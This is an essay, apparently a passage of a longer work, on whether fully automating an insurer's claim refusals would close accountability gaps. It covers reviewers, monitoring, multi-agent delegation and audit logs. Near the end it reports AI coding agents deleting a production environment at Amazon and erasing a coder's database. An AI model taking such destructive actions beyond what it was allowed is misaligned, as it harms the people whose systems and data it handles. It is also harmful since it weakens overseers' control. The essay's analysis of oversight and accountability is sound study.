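The barriers that remain as models improve could also weaken human review. Suppose AI became good enough to handle everything at the insurer except the approval, which stayed with a person for legal reasons. Bara argues that the better AI performs, the harder it is to justify spending time on oversight. The insurer would then have more reason to cut the 100 seconds per claim further. The reviewer would still have to sign each refusal, with less time to read the file and less experience of assessing claims than reviewers have now.

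## Whether full automation would close the gap

A reviewer who signs refusals without time to read the files protects nobody, so the insurer might do better to remove the reviewer and let its software decide. The argument for doing this is short:

1. Accountability gaps arise at handoffs between people and software.
2. Full automation removes those handoffs.
3. So full automation closes accountability gaps.

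Full automation would not necessarily close every accountability gap, because not all gaps come from partial automation. The gap in OQ's case lay between two companies, and Thompson found that responsibility could disappear among officials with no software involved. But full automation would be worth considering even if it closed only some gaps, and it would solve several problems that partial automation creates.

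### What the insurer would gain

The decision record for the burst-pipe claim has 13 entries, now stored in at least five places. A single system that handled the whole claim could write them in one format, under one claim number. It also wouldn't need an entry for what the reviewer looked at, which is the hardest entry to trust.

Under full automation, there would be no reviewer to blame for a score they could not check. The insurer also could not defend a refusal by pointing to an employee who had clicked "approve", as Cigna tried to do with its doctors. In the EU, the refusal would clearly fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the insurer would need one of the exceptions to the ban on solely automated decisions.

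Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that human approval fails because people stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that some commentators, such as the legal scholar Orly Lobel, want the law to take people out of certain decisions altogether. It adds that if software became better than human tax specialists, company directors could probably fulfil their duties without having a person check its work.

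The insurer's software is not yet accurate enough to run without reviewers. It wrongly refuses 40 claims a day, and the reviewers correct only 14 of them, so 26 claimants wrongly get a refusal letter. Without the reviewers, all 40 would. If the software made fewer than 26 such errors a day, the insurer could drop the reviewers and still refuse fewer honest people than it does now.

### The people who remain

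Even with no reviewer, someone at the insurer would commission the system, the provider would supply it, the data team would configure it, engineers would maintain it and an employee would hear appeals. The handoffs between them would remain, so score updates and misread dates could still go unreported.

Full automation would remove one handoff problem. The data team could no longer assume that a reviewer would catch the 40 errors, so somebody would have to defend a cut-off that refuses 40 honest people a day. That might be the best argument for full automation, because the insurer would have to face a choice that the reviewer's presence now hides.

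Calling a system "autonomous" can hide the human choices behind it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant use the word for a being that can give itself moral law. A company that explains a failure by the system's autonomy draws attention away from the people who set the system's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

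*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) considers what organisations can do when agents produce decisions faster than people can approve them, and finds drawbacks to every option. One option is to accept openly that the system acts alone, which shifts accountability from individuals to the organisation as a whole. A claimant in court might not mind this, since courts often treat a company as a single actor. Inside the company, it repeats Thompson's collective answer unless somebody has the job of finding out what went wrong.

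### Faults that spread before anyone notices

Software applies the same mistake to every similar case, as Robodebt did with income averaging. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes how such a mistake can stay hidden. In his example, a fraudulent payment gets a risk score of 0.62 instead of 0.85 because the customer's data is out of date. The payment falls below the threshold for review, so nobody opens a case, and its record looks like that of an honest payment. A wrong refusal is equally hard to find if nobody appeals.

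Monitoring catches many of these faults because missing or outdated data usually changes the overall pattern of inputs, but it can miss an error that doesn't change the pattern. If the insurer's software swapped two claimants' invoices, both dates would be real and the day's statistics would look normal, but the insurer would decide both claims on the wrong facts.

Reviewers who protect few individual claimants can still help an insurer detect a faulty update. Suppose an update causes 20 extra wrong refusals a day, and reviewers catch only one such error in ten. If each catch is independent of the others, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one on the first day. If they report it, the data team can look at the update that evening. Without reviewers, the insurer may have to wait for appeals. If those take three weeks to arrive, it will have wrongly refused 300 more people in 15 working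 days. An insurer that removed the reviewers would therefore need to re-examine a random sample of refusals every day instead.

Full automation also means that nobody can give their reasons for refusing a claim, because no person made the decision. This matters least when the software applies a written rule, because the claimant can dispute the facts it used, such as dates, in a way they can't dispute a score. But if the claim is an exception, such as one for a pipe that froze in a power cut, nobody considers whether the rule should apply unless the claimant appeals.

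### The type of software matters

Solozobov compares four types of system by the records they produce without extra tools. He looks for six things: the context of a decision, its logic, the boundary between outcomes, signs of the decision's quality, any override or referral to a person, and the order and timing of events.

| Type of system | Example at the insurer | Records it produces by itself (of 6) |
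|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Refuse if the damage predates the policy | 5 |
| Learned model with written rules | Score the claim, then refuse at 80 or above | 3 |
| Learned model with a human reviewer | A reviewer considers the score and decides | 1 |
| Several AI agents | Agents divide the claim among themselves and settle it | 0 |

The ranking doesn't follow the degree of automation. A model combined with written rules needs no reviewer, yet it leaves better records than a model with a reviewer, because the rules state the threshold and the grounds for referring a case to a person. Replacing the reviewer with written rules could therefore improve the insurer's records, but using a group of agents instead could ruin them.

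Solozobov assigned all 24 ratings himself by reasoning about how each type works, not by examining systems in use. The ranking stays the same if a record that needs extra tools counts as half, although the agents' score then rises from 0 to 0.17 out of 1. He warns that the ratings measure available evidence, not how well anyone governs the system. Robodebt's averaging formula was a written rule, and perfect records would not have made the department answer for it.

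### When agents divide a claim between companies

Suppose the insurer replaces its software with an orchestrator, an AI agent that delegates parts of a task to other agents. For the burst-pipe claim, it asks one company's agent whether the damage happened during the period of cover and another's whether the claim looks fraudulent. The first agent passes the invoice to a third company's agent, which reads the date with 60% confidence. The first agent then replies to the orchestrator "no, before cover began", leaving out the confidence figure.

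Solozobov identifies several problems with such an arrangement. There is no longer a single decision to record, because the refusal results from many smaller ones. The evidence is scattered, since each agent keeps its own log and the logs may not share a claim number. The instructions and reasoning that led an agent to act may vanish when it finishes its task, so the insurer can see that an agent answered "no" but not why. It is also unclear who is responsible, because the orchestrator has authority over the task but little access to the other agents' work, while the agent that read the invoice had no information about the policy.

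A harmful result may not require an error. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) warns that steps which are each authorised can add up to an outcome that nobody approved. For example, one agent may be allowed to set a 24-hour deadline for documents, another to close claims with missing documents, and a third to send refusals for closed claims. Together they would refuse any claimant who missed the deadline because they were on holiday.

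Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, the rules and limits it checked, what it delegated and what it returned, with identifiers that link these records. An agent can invent a plausible reason afterwards, so its explanation needs outside evidence, such as a record from the program that enforced the limit. He expects this to make four of the six kinds of record partly available, but the agents' logic and the line between outcomes would remain unavailable.

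The remedy also depends on providers disclosing what happens inside their agents. If one refuses, the insurer can record only what it sent the agent and what it got back. This claimant could face three companies that withhold their reasoning, not just one as OQ did. Solozobov hasn't built or tested the remedy, so its cost is unknown.

Somebody also has to put the records together. In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety. The resulting consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes guidance on this. Developers should build agents that log their inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning. Deployers should adapt the logs to their own use and protect them from tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer must keep the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations, and should keep human oversight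 coherent along the chain.

This duty falls on the insurer if it runs the orchestrator, and on the provider if the insurer buys the whole service. In the second case, the insurer needs a contract that gives it the records. The guidance is sensible because it gives an investigator one place to start, but it isn't law, and it gives the orchestrator's operator no power to obtain records from anyone else.

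### Amazon and its coding agent

An outage at Amazon shows that people can argue about blame even when an agent has acted by itself. In mid-December 2025, customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's account of the report. A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

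Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It said no customers had asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts unless users change the setting, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

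In the commentary *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a longtime observer of AWS, accuses Amazon of cutting staff, pushing the remaining employees to use AI and then "blaming the humans for not supervising the AI properly".

Despite their different language, both sides agree that the agent deleted the environment and could do so because of permissions people had given it. Either narrower permissions or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the outage, so "user error" was only one of the causes. It is also unclear which user was at fault, because Amazon has not said in its statement who configured the role that the engineer used. No independent investigator has published findings, so outsiders have to choose between the accounts of anonymous employees and of a company that sells the tool.

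Amazon explained the outage and changed its procedures, so this was mostly a dispute about blame and not a lasting accountability gap. Its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which adds a check by a second person. No more than six months later, Amazon's own security executive said that such checks fail.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI". But Nolan (2026), citing other outlets in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Blaming the engineer also overlooks whoever should have kept the wiki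 up to date.

Alexey Grigorev, the coder in Nolan's title, had less room to dispute his responsibility. He let Anthropic's Claude Code update a website, and after a setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent erased a database with years of course material. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had set up the laptop, instructed the agent and removed the safety checks, so he could both explain the loss and answer for it. In a large company, different people usually do these things.

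### Three arrangements for the insurer

The insurer could let software decide every claim, return every claim to people, or keep using both and redivide the work so that each phase has one owner.

Full automation would suit the 900 or so claims a day that the software recommends paying. If the software pays a claim by mistake, the insurer bears the loss, and claimants who are paid rarely ask for reasons. Full automation would be much less suitable for refusals, at least while the software gets 40 of every 100 wrong.

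Returning every decision to people would give each claimant somebody who had read the file and could explain the result. Some evidence suggests that people do no worse without a risk score. In an experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a risk score did not make participants' pretrial decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

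But having people decide every claim would be expensive, and people are inconsistent. If a careful decision takes half an hour, 1,000 claims a day would need about 72 employees instead of four. To improve on the present 26 wrongful refusals a day, those employees would have to wrongly refuse fewer than 2.8% of the 940 valid claims. Employees can also lose information when they pass a file between them, even if no software is involved.

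Redrawing the division would mean giving each phase an owner who has what they need to answer for it:

| Phase | Owner | Information needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Head of intake | How confident the software is in each date | Send uncertain dates to an employee |
| Analysis | Data team leader | Test results and notice of every update | Reject an update |
| Recommendation | Head of claims | How many honest people each cut-off would refuse | Change the cut-off and the time for review |
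| Approval | Reviewer | The invoice, the policy and the score | Pay, refuse or ask for more evidence |
| Execution | Head of payments | Who or what authorised each letter | Stop letters and payments |
| Review | Head of appeals | The full decision record | Reverse a refusal and require a repair |

The software would pay the 900 claims by itself, leaving the four reviewers almost 17 minutes for each of the other 100. In the test with planted errors, reviewers caught 60% of the mistakes that didn't involve misread dates. If showing them the invoice helped them catch misread dates at the same rate, they would catch 24 of the 40 errors, and 16 people a day would be wrongly refused. The extra time might reduce that number further, but the insurer would have to plant new errors to find out.

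| | Full automation | People decide everything | One owner per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals a day | 40 | Unknown | About 16, if reviewers catch 60% of errors |
| Staff deciding claims | None before an appeal | About 72 | Four |
| Who can explain a refusal | Someone who can interpret the records | The employee who decided | The reviewer, with help from the other owners |
| Main weakness | Faults spread quickly | Cost and inconsistency | Owners may blame one another |

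On these invented figures, redrawing the division is the best choice for the insurer, but only if the owners actually hold the powers assigned to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses "tracing" for the requirement that someone can trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it. A manager who can neither understand nor influence the system fails this test, even if the organisation chart lists them as responsible. If the head of claims needed the board's permission to give reviewers more time, the board would have to answer for how much time reviewers get.

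Owners could still blame one another for what happens between phases. The insurer could hold whoever passes on a result responsible for any information missing from it, so the head of intake would be accountable for leaving out the 60%. The head of claims would reply to every claimant, so that claimants wouldn't have to work out which owner to ask, and would have the authority to demand an explanation from the other five owners.

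The provider is not part of this arrangement. If it refuses to give notice of updates or hand over its test results, the data team leader can't answer for the analysis phase. The insurer would then have to find another provider or replace the score with written rules that its own staff can explain.
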